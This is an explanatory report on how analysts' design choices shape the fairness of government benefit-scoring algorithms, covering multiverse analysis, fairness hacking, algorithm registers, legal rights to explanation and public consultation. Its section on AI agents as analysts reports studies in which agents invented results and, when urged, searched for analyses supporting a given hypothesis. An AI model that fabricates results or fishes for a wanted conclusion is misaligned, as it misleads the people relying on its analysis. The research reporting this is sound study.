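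Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* as a response to forking paths in psychology. They tried it on a published study which had found that women's religiosity varied with their menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Five choices about the data could reasonably be made in more than one way, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates. For the first experiment, with 275 women, the options gave 120 consistent combinations. The published result was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 combinations (6%) produced a significant result. If the cycle had no effect, about 5% would do so on average.

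In the second experiment, 49% of 210 combinations gave a significant result for social attitudes. Much of the disagreement came from how to classify women who said they were dating or involved with only one partner. The effect was significant in nearly every combination that counted them as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. In such cases, Steegen et al. recommend "deflating" the multiverse with better measurement. A clearer question about relationship status would have removed this choice and cut the 120 combinations in the first experiment to 40. If the researchers had instead committed to one analysis in advance, a common safeguard in science, readers would still have seen only one of the 120 results.

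Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a method similar to multiverse analysis. They sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with marks beneath each point for the options that produced it. A reader can then see whether, say, all the high estimates come from one type of model. Their method also includes a statistical test of the curve as a whole, which the original multiverse analysis lacked. However, Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, notes that such curves don't work well for very large numbers of combinations, which decision systems easily produce.

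### Dividing up the spread

For the fifth step, analysts can use *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread of the results among the choices. Suppose the benefits office varies only the rule for missing incomes and the number of checks. For each system, it measures the gap, in percentage points, between two groups' false positive rates.

| | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | 14 | 30 |
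| Enter a typical income | 18 | 18 |

The average gap is 20 points. The variance is the average squared distance from it, (6² + 10² + 2² + 2²) / 4 = 36, and it has three parts:

- **The income rule.** Systems that enter zero average 22 points and systems that enter a typical income average 18. Both are 2 points from the overall average, so this part is 2² = 4, or 11% of the variance.
- **The number of checks.** Systems with 100 checks average 16 points and systems with 300 average 24. This part is 4² = 16, or 44%.
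- **The interaction.** The remaining 16, another 44%, arises because the effect of one choice depends on the other.

An analyst who had already chosen to use typical incomes would conclude that the number of checks made no difference, but when zeros are used instead, tripling the number of checks more than doubles the gap.

### 61,440 systems from one data set

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied multiverse analysis to the fairness of prediction models. They used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year, and predicted who had public health insurance. They varied nine choices:

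| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Variables to leave out | None; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups to drop from the training data | None; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Put numerical variables on a common scale | No; yes |
| Age | Exact; ten-year bands; three equal-sized groups; four equal-sized groups |
| Income | Exact; $10,000 bands; three equal-sized groups; four equal-sized groups |
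| Coding of ordered categories | A separate yes-or-no variable for each; a single numbered scale |
| Type of model | Logistic regression; penalised regression; random forest; gradient boosting |
| Balance the training and test data | No; by insurance status; by race; by both |
| Threshold | A score of 0.5; the lowest-scoring 10% count as uninsured; the lowest-scoring 25% do |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 systems.

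For each system, they calculated the *equalised odds difference*, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. It runs from 0, when both rates are the same for every group, to 1. In Amsterdam's first model, the true positive rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were 14.8 percentage points apart and the false positive rates 18.0 points apart, so the equalised odds difference was 0.18. The census data had nine racial groups, so there the measure depends on the most unequal of 36 pairs.

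The 61,440 fairness scores covered the whole range from 0, the fairest, to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, and its correlation with the fairness scores was only 0.19, so it accounted for less than 4% of their variation. An agency that picked the most accurate system would have learned almost nothing about how equally it treated the groups. Some of the systems were poor candidates anyway, including a few that did not correctly identify a single insured person. A system that gives everyone the same answer also scores 0, so a perfect fairness score is not enough reason to choose a system.

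With nine choices, the variance has 511 parts, one for each choice and one for each possible interaction. Three of them dominated:

| Part | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| How the analysts balanced the training and test data | 0.375 |
| The balancing and the threshold together (interaction) | 0.313 |
| The threshold | 0.081 |
| Largest of the other 508 | 0.008 |

The interaction was strong enough to reverse an analyst's advice. Counting the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured produced the least fair systems when the analysts balanced the data by insurance status, and the fairest on average otherwise. Leaving race out of the variables was not among the most influential choices on its own, though many people would expect it to matter most. Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices would matter most in other systems.

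### Fairness hacking

In a second study, they kept each model and its predictions fixed and changed only how they tested it. They could compare all the racial groups separately, or compare white people with everyone else. If they had dropped any groups from the training data, they could keep those groups in the test data or drop them there too. They could test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles, people in San Francisco, or US citizens. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate a model.

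For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of these scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues examined two models, one with a typical amount of variation and one with a lot. They scored 0.638 and 1.000 under the evaluation from the first study, but each scored a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

Simson and colleagues call it *fairness hacking* when someone chooses an evaluation to make a model look fair. Other researchers have used the term for calculating several fairness measures and reporting only the one that looks best. But an agency that has publicly committed to one measure could still make its model look fair by choosing which groups to compare and whom to include in the test, even if every number it published was correct. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting the scores from all the evaluations, and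 suggest that people with a stake in a system could ask for them.

### How much of the spread is real?

The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, or ten people in every 100,000. The equalised odds difference is the largest gap between any two groups, so a few people can determine the whole system's score.

Suppose a model finds 60% of the true cases in every group, but the test data contain only two true cases from the smallest group. The model will find neither of them 16% of the time, one of them 48% of the time and both 36% of the time. The measured gap between this group and the others is then 60, 10 or 40 percentage points, respectively. The equalised odds difference averages about 0.29, even though the model works equally well for every group.

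*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that this is a general problem. In simulations, all the common ways of summarising gaps between many groups, including those in Fairlearn, the software that Simson and colleagues later used, overstated the gaps. The error is worst when some groups are small. Lum and colleagues propose using the variance between groups instead of the largest gap, and subtracting the part that chance would produce. They tried this on a model that predicts incomes from US census records, where one age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. Before the correction, true positive rates appeared to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups, but afterwards they no longer did.

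The top scores in Simson and colleagues' study are probably due largely to small groups. A score of exactly 1 means that one group's rate is 0% and another's is 100%, which seems very unlikely for two large groups with models this mediocre. A score of exactly 0 is also suspicious, because two large groups would almost never have identical error rates unless the model gave everyone the same answer. Some test subsets were single regions, where certain groups may have had very few members.

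Small groups may also explain why balancing the data came first. Balancing affects who ends up in the training and test data. With large groups, this makes little difference to the make-up of either set, but with a group of ten, it can decide whether the test data include three members, one or none. If there are none, the group drops out of the comparison and the largest gap may shrink. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random splits and got very similar results. That rules out a single unlucky split, but small groups could still explain the result, because every new split would again have only a few people from the smallest group.

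The multiverse also gives every option equal weight, even though some are much harder to defend than others. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping racial groups, but included that option because researchers do it. By contrast, testing a system only in San Francisco would be reasonable if the agency used it only there. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. The frequency depends on which options are listed. If analysts add three more ways to group ages, the systems that group ages will outnumber those that use exact ages by even more, but their results won't be any more credible.

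Gelman was also one of the four people who proposed the method in 2016. Rohrer and colleagues still consider it valuable as long as nobody takes it too seriously. They describe a multiverse of political-science models whose results varied widely. A critic, Katrin Auspurg, settled on one precise question and found that many of the models were no longer justified and that these had produced much of the variation. In another case, two teams ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices, looked at girls' use of social media, and found a substantial negative association.

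No one has published a rerun of the census study without the tiny groups and the weakest options, so it is unknown how much of the spread would remain. The German unemployment study gives some idea, because it compared two large groups and used rules that an employment service might adopt. For most of its models, helping the middle half instead of the highest-scoring 25% reversed the gap between Germans and non-Germans. This is good independent evidence that the threshold rule can matter a great deal. The evidence that the data split matters is much weaker, and the figure of 94.51% is best treated as an upper limit on how far a careful agency's fairness score could move.

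### What an agency could do with it

The nine design choices and three evaluation choices gave 1,720,320 results, but an agency doesn't have to run every combination. Simson and colleagues drew random samples of 1% of their systems, about 614 each, and repeated the variance decomposition on every sample. The shares of variance had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis. The ranking of all 511 parts of the decomposition was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.529. A small sample therefore identifies the few choices that matter most but doesn't reliably rank the minor ones. It could also miss a rare combination that does unusual harm.

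Simson and colleagues describe four levels of effort. At the first, an agency writes down its choices and the alternatives, which takes no computing. At the second, it evaluates its finished model in several ways, which takes little computing because it doesn't have to train anything new. At the third, it runs a sample of the possible systems, and at the fourth, it runs all of them. Simson has released free software called multiversum for the last two levels.

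Before choosing a system, the benefits office could run all 144 and record each applicant's result and each system's fairness score. It could then see which applicants every system flags and which only a few flag. If the differences came mainly from the rule for missing incomes, the office could pay for better data. If they came mainly from the threshold, it could ask the town council or the public where to set it.

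The office should not simply adopt the system with the best fairness score, because that score may be partly due to luck or to an option that nobody would defend on its own. It also has to decide whose options go on the list, since leaving out an awkward one can make a system look more robust than it is. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes collecting the options from many people to make such omissions harder.

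### AI agents as analysts

The study of red cards in football used 61 human analysts. Researchers can now give the same task to AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) and repeat it thousands of times. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with the football data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. All agents working on a data set received the same hypothesis and had to estimate the same quantity, so their results could not differ because of the question. They made all other decisions themselves.

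The researchers used four AI models released in 2025 and five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. In the fourth, the researchers asked the agent to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, and in the fifth they encouraged it to search aggressively for a supporting result. Another AI model checked the 4,946 runs and rejected those with faults such as invented results, leaving 3,303 (67%).

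Agents disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in the election surveys even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming data. Instructions that merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The check was failed by 57% of the aggressive runs and 23% of the neutral ones, and excluding these runs narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

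*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of beliefs. Agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, in four fields including public health and political science. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that their analyses differed between runs even with the same instructions and settings. It recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

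These agents tested scientific hypotheses rather than building systems to score benefit claimants, but an analyst in a public agency who asks an AI assistant to "clean the data and fit a model" also gets one of a similar range of possible analyses, and may never see the choices it involved. A list drawn up in advance may also miss some of those choices. According to *ForkSCOPE*, about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their fixed list of categories, and in one example such a choice changed the conclusion.

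The same agents can help to check an agency's documentation. Bertran and colleagues asked them to repeat one human team's analysis from the football study using the team's written method, and let them depart from it where necessary. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the team's unrecorded choices mattered little. An agency could give agents the description and data for a scoring system and have them rebuild it many times. If the rebuilt systems flagged very different people, the description would be missing choices that matter.

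## Public records and legal rights to an explanation

People can rebuild a scoring system from its description only if the agency publishes that description. Several governments now ask their agencies to do so, and people affected by a decision can sometimes use the law to demand more. How much they learn depends on which of the analysts' choices a document covers and who may read it. It also matters whether they can read it before the agency starts using the system or only after a dispute.

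### Registers and impact assessments

The Dutch government keeps an algorithm register, a public list in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, 40% more than in July 2025. Each description has fields for the algorithm's purpose and advantages, the role of staff, risk management, data and technical design. The total is a poor guide to coverage because it includes minor tools, such as software that blacks out personal data in documents. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, but Gouda and Roermond had not joined, and dozens of other municipalities had joined without publishing anything.

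In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems that central government reported were in the register, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Some of the missing systems were experiments. DataGuidance reports that agencies must register only the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, while an undated summary by Eurofound, an EU agency, describes registration as voluntary for now. If only high-risk systems must be registered, agencies have a reason to classify theirs as lower-risk. Ewout Irrgang of the Court of Audit said there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (DutchNews.nl, 2024). In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority was still worried about the lack of progress on registration (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026).

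The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard dates from 2021 and became mandatory for central government in 2025. Its template has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed second tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The second tier includes a field for alternatives considered, but it mainly covers ways of doing the job without an algorithm, not other targets or thresholds.

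By April 2026 there were 125 UK records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had met a goal of publishing a record for every tool they had identified as in scope by March 2025. The goal excluded public bodies attached to departments, and the mandatory rule doesn't cover local councils.

Canada's federal agencies have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels of impact. At level 2, for example, the agency needs a peer review, basic bias testing and a way for staff to override the system. Because the questions come before launch, they could prompt an agency to reconsider a choice while it is still easy to change. But most of them allow only a yes or no, or an option from a list. In *Is This Not Enough?*,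 Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that only nine of the 65 questions about risk in one assessment asked for a long written answer.

### Smart Check's entry, choice by choice

Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, the city's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, shows how much a register can leave out. The table compares the entry with what journalists later reported.

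| Choice | What the entry states | What the journalists added |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether an application is "research-worthy", learned from historical data | The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation |
| Variables | 15 data points on home address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income | The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode |
| Type of model | Nothing | An explainable boosting machine |
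| Threshold | Nothing | A score of 0.56 |
| Fairness measure | The city "analysed the bias" | The false positive share |
| Reweighting | Nothing | Past cases counted for more or less depending on nationality and label |
| Rejected options | Only a comparison with the existing method | Other fairness measures, such as the false discovery rate |

The city released several versions of the model after a public records request, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and Lighthouse Reports also received extensive documentation. The entry links to the city's data-protection assessment, so a detail missing from the entry may still have been public. But a welfare applicant who read only the entry would not have learned the threshold, the fairness measure or the reweighting.

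The field for technical design repeats three advantages from an earlier field instead of describing the model. One is that the model treats groups more equally than the existing method "on almost all sensitive characteristics". A reader can't check this without knowing which fairness measure the city used.

The entry is also out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, more than two years after the pilot ended. It lists the status as "out of use", but still describes the pilot as a test that the city will use to decide whether to adopt the model. It doesn't mention that the bias reversed during the pilot, and it still includes the claim that the model selects applications better than staff do.

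### What visa applicants could work out

Das and colleagues compared official disclosures about a Canadian visa system with the questions applicants asked each other. The system sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible. Only an officer can refuse an application, and officers do not see the system's rules or its analysis of the case.

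The researchers read the system's impact assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They then closely read the three groups specifically about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

An applicant could learn from the official documents that the model was a decision tree and that officers made all the refusals. The peer review also showed that reviewers had suggested trying random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. The immigration department kept decision trees because they were easier to explain, which is a rare published example of an agency giving a reason for rejecting an alternative. Das and colleagues do not mention any comparison of how the other models would have sorted the applicants.

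The assessment gave little detail on which features the model used, how it defined the levels of complexity, or how they affected an applicant's wait. It described bias tests and logs of staff overrides, but repeatedly noted that many of these records were not public.

Applicants compared cases to try to fill the gaps. One person described a friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, and asked whether C$1,500 was "not enough" for a layover of about four hours. Others asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up. The assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", while people on Reddit described job offers that could lapse and parents who might not arrive in time for a birth.

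The study can't show that the sorting system caused these problems. Officers made the refusals, the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts, and the people posting may never have seen the assessment. But the official documents mostly explain how the department controls its model, while the applicants wanted to know what would count in a case like theirs.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

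People in the EU can sometimes demand an explanation of their own case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had relied on the agency's automated assessment to refuse a woman a €10-a-month contract. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

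According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

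The ruling's duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" does not give people a right to learn how they would have fared under models the analysts rejected. The court's comparison changes the person's data but keeps the model fixed. A woman who wants to know whether another defensible model would have accepted her would need to see the result of running her existing data through that model.

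The right also applies only to automated decisions. According to Smart Check's entry, its decisions are not automated, because staff review the model's advice. An agency that adds a human review may therefore not owe this explanation. However, in an earlier case about German credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws heavily on it. An agency whose staff nearly always follow the model would therefore find it harder to refuse an explanation.

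The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. If such a system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. Developers must also document their key design choices, including their reasons and certain trade-offs. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a record of rejected options, but the documentation is for regulators and need not show how another option would have changed anyone's result.

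The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on these high-risk systems. In mid-2026 a proposal to postpone them to 2 December 2027 was still awaiting adoption, according to Agent Liability (2026), a guide for companies that run AI agents. The parts of the Act already in force, which included bans on certain practices and duties for developers of general-purpose models, did not require anyone to explain a benefit decision to a claimant. In December 2026 a claimant can rely on the GDPR, but can rely on the high-risk duties only if the EU did not adopt the postponement. Even without the postponement, the Act as passed in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

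### How a lawsuit opened Idaho's formula

A lawsuit in Idaho revealed far more about a formula than a register entry would have. The state's Medicaid programme pays for care that allows about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live outside institutions. Each year an assessor records each person's needs, and a spreadsheet converts them into a budget. One woman's calculation for 2011 to 2012 started at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

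The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho got involved when people reported that the state had suddenly cut their budgets by 20% or 30%. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), its legal director says the state refused to explain the figures on the grounds that the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU sued, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. When the ACLU's lawyers questioned officials under oath, each official said somebody else understood the calculation.

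The state had built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how it lost most of them:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly erroneous records | about 2,210 |
| After removing records whose Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | about 1,570 |
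| After removing other incomplete or unbelievable records | 998 |
| Records the statistical software could use | 733 |

The state therefore used only 21% of the records it started with. The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first cut. The state had good reason to discard some records, since one showed a budget of $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant, but a large enough sample can be unrepresentative, and a change of database had left one region substantially underrepresented.

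A later analysis found that the software had rejected the last 265 records because they lacked crucial information from the needs assessments. The state had not investigated the rejections at the time, so even an honest register entry written in the year the tool was built could not have included this reason.

The state itself estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. State staff had once been able to review budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. The share of all budgets that were too low was probably smaller, since people with adequate budgets had less reason to seek a review. The state had since abolished these reviews, had not updated the formula every year as it knew it should, and had never counted how many people received too little.

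In March 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a better formula and to test it regularly. In June, a partial judgment in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* gave participants the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future methods and models, along with related studies and data. These records could reveal options the state tried and rejected, if its analysts wrote them down. But the right took more than four years of litigation to win and applies to one programme.

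Secrecy remained a problem in 2023, when the court ruled on access to the manual for another assessment tool, which the state described as proprietary. According to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), one option for the state was to find a tool for which such information was available.

### Buying a system and the policy inside it

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies that buy a system often let the vendor make policy choices, such as what the system should predict and how to balance false positives against false negatives. When a US federal agency makes policy itself, it usually has to invite public comment and give reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". But the law exempts contracts from the rules on public comment. Purchasing rules are mainly meant to secure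 a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. The vendor can therefore make policy choices without any public record of the reasons.

Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from 2002, when the US Department of Agriculture barred several groceries serving Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. Its fraud-detection system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and purchases for whole-dollar amounts. But the shops' customers often came in groups of two or three, ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze. Whether to use one model for all shoppers or separate models for different communities was a policy decision, although it looked like a technical one.

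An agency that leaves judgement calls about an algorithm to a vendor may be unable to explain them later. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail on how it was developed. In most cases, the agency's documents showed that it did not have the model or its design.

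Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy, with expert advice, public involvement and published reasons. Those reasons could also cover the alternatives an agency rejected. In a 1983 case they cite, the Supreme Court faulted a federal regulator for scrapping a car-safety rule without considering a version that required airbags. If courts applied the same standard to a scoring system, the agency would have to explain why it chose its target or threshold over an obvious alternative.

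Agencies can also make poorly justified choices in systems they build themselves, as Idaho's staff did in the state's budget formula and Australian officials did in Robodebt. Buying a system adds another obstacle to explaining such choices, because the vendor may hold the only record of them and have a commercial interest in keeping it secret.

### Gaming, cost and readers

Agencies and vendors often object that people will game a system if they know how it works. In Idaho, the publisher of a test that helped set people's budgets warned that releasing it would encourage "teaching to the test". A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, so the court weighed this concern against the risk of mistakes and decided that participants needed access. It suggested releasing only the pages necessary for an appeal and restricting their further use.

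The risk of gaming depends on which choice the agency reveals. A dishonest applicant who knows that a certain kind of bank transfer triggers a check can avoid such transfers, but he would gain little from knowing the city's fairness measure or how many records its analysts discarded. Secrecy can also encourage gaming. Das and colleagues suggest that visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may misrepresent their circumstances, though the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

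Disclosure also takes staff time. Idaho estimated that replacing the names in its data with anonymous identifiers would take 160 hours or more, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction*. But secrecy was expensive too. The plaintiffs spent about $50,000 on testing the formula, and in 2016 the court awarded them $400,234 in legal fees. Much of the testing reconstructed choices that the state could have recorded at the time, and a short note on each batch of discarded records would probably have cost far less.

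There is less evidence on whether people read these disclosures. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). If few people read them, that may be due more to how agencies publish them than to a lack of public interest.

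A technical record can also help people who never read it. In Idaho, a few experts examined the formula on behalf of thousands of participants. One service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read even their budget notices.

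## Showing the choices to affected people and asking for their judgement

Public records usually explain a choice after someone has made it, and many of the people it affects will never read them. Researchers and a few agencies have tried showing people the choices directly and asking what they think. This gives people a chance to object before an agency acts on a choice, if someone explains it in terms they can follow and someone with authority listens to their answer.

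### Comics and multiverses

Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comics to show frontline workers and unhoused people an algorithm for homelessness services, including its target, its data and how staff used it. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, include this study among several in which communities challenged a system's premises but the institutions had no way to take the challenge into account.

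In 2025, Simson and colleagues asked members of the public to judge options in a machine-learning multiverse, and used the answers to narrow the set of possible systems. A few judgements can remove a large share of the systems, and they need not require any statistics. In the team's earlier census study, four of the five options for the training data dropped at least one racial group. If a panel had rejected all four, the number of systems would have fallen from 61,440 to 12,288. If it had also refused to let the model use race as a variable, 6,144 would have remained, a tenth of the original number.

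But ruling out nine-tenths of the systems might not make the remaining ones much more alike, because the most influential choice in the census study was how the analysts balanced the training and test data. That choice is much harder to explain to a panel. An agency should therefore find out which choices change the results before it decides what to ask people about.

### Asking what would be fair

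In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) tested a way to find out what people consider fair in child-welfare prediction. They interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, using synthetic cases based on data from Allegheny County.

Each interview was a video call of about 90 minutes. Participants first saw pairs of cases on cards listing details such as the child's age, the family's race and the type of allegation. They said whether the algorithm should give both cases the same priority or treat only one as high-risk. Later they saw the algorithm's predictions, chose how much each detail should count when judging whether two cases were alike, and looked at charts of the algorithm's accuracy for different groups.

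The researchers also used drawings to explain three approaches to fairness and asked about each approach for five characteristics, including race and the child's age.

| Approach | In favour, all five characteristics | In favour, race | In favour, child's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates for each group | 66.7% | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Same share of each group rated high-risk | 43.3% | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
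| Leave the characteristic out of the model | 41.7% | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Participants often gave good reasons. Many pointed out that some age groups may face more abuse than others, so an algorithm that rated the same share of each group as high-risk could be wrong. This is the base-rate problem that made Amsterdam's fairness measures conflict. Some participants wanted to leave race out because using it could bring in racism, while others wanted to include it so that the algorithm could correct for racism.

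The percentages are a poor guide to what an agency should do. People who supported equal error rates mostly wanted high accuracy for everyone. In the interviews, participants generally opposed making the algorithm less accurate for one group to match another, though some accepted it. An agency would be misreading the answers if it took the 66.7% as a mandate to lower accuracy for one group.

Participants also understood the questions differently. Some thought they were being asked whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether equal rates were necessary, and others whether someone should force the algorithm to produce them. A vote would therefore put two people with almost the same view on opposite sides. One said yes to equal shares of high-risk ratings but thought a gap could also be fine. The other thought similar shares were ideal but said no, because a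 fair algorithm did not have to produce them.

The pairs of cases produced more agreement, with a majority for one answer in 11 of 14 pairs. But participants were unanimous about only one pair, where they all gave priority to the more serious allegation. When the only difference was the child's age, six chose the younger child and five wanted equal priority. Participants found it hard to compare cases that differed in many ways at once.

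Participants can also agree because of what the cards leave out. One pair of families differed in race and in the number of earlier reports, and all but one participant gave priority to the family with more reports. Many of Allegheny's call screeners, who see how such records come about, thought the county's tool gave too much weight to past contact with public agencies. The participants might have disagreed more if the cards had explained that some families are reported more often for reasons other than abuse.

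The study tested a method and was not a consultation by the county. None of the four parents is described as having been investigated, so the study is weak evidence of what investigated families think.

### What people want to know when a system flags them

People who have just received a warning letter have more urgent questions than which fairness measure an agency used. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, choosing equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest in four other countries.

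The interviews used Amsterdam's model for prioritising reports of illegal holiday rentals, which the city had not put into use by January 2024. Participants read an invented news item, then a letter addressed to them that accused them of renting illegally. It warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they got an information sheet based on the city's register entry. It described the system's purpose, data and type of model, and listed what had raised the person's score, such as the street code (+3.87) and an anonymous report (+2.5).

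All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of scores did not explain this. One said, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to hear which rule they had broken. Participants imagined three explanations for the letter: they had broken the rules, they had rented with a licence, or they had not rented at all. The third case was the only one in which some of them began to question the system beyond its result, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

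What people would challenge depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those with little knowledge were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not know how they would use the information. Those with medium knowledge wanted details of the data so they could ask about bias and privacy. Only people with experience of fairness in AI wanted to question the weights and how the developers had built the model. They could recognise which design choices were subjective and use this in an objection.

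The information sheet may have contributed to this pattern. It presented a finished system, omitted the threshold and the rejected options, and described the data as free of bias. Someone who cannot criticise a "random forest" might still have a view on whether an anonymous report should count for so much, especially if the sheet showed who would be flagged without that report. The study did not test this.

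Many participants wanted an independent third party with both legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. They thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system itself as a group. If many people received the same letter, they could compare their cases and look for repeated errors. Several objected to having to correct the system's mistakes at all, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. One suggested the city should talk to people before sending any warning.

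EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* describes a dispute with Amsterdam in which affected people met between every step of the campaign and helped decide the next one. They supported strong legal action but feared the personal exposure it could bring. They decided to prepare a court case with the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom as a party, and began by sending the city a letter of demands.

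The interviews did not change any system, and the participants were responding only to an imagined accusation. They also owned or rented homes that they could let to tourists. Welfare applicants may have less time to object than these participants, and more to lose if they annoy the agency.

### Trying out a score

People can also learn about a model by changing its inputs. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website also shown as a physical installation, lets visitors explore in real time the welfare-fraud model that Lighthouse Reports obtained from the city. Anyone with access to a model can change one characteristic of an imaginary person, such as gender or fluency in Dutch, and see what happens to the score. Visitors can see that a change in language skill has raised the score without knowing what a decision tree is.

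A real welfare recipient would find it harder to reproduce her own score, because she would need her values for all 315 variables, including the number of words in her caseworker's notes. Amsterdam's Smart Check used only 15 variables. Journalists made up a hypothetical applicant and scored that person with the released model, according to Pulitzer Center.

People cannot tell from access to a model alone whether its scores are right. Without the labels, which Rotterdam never released, a visitor who gets a high score cannot check how often similar people had broken a rule. The model also contains only the options its analysts chose, so a visitor cannot use it to see how the same person would have scored if the analysts had left out caseworkers' impressions or predicted only deliberate fraud.

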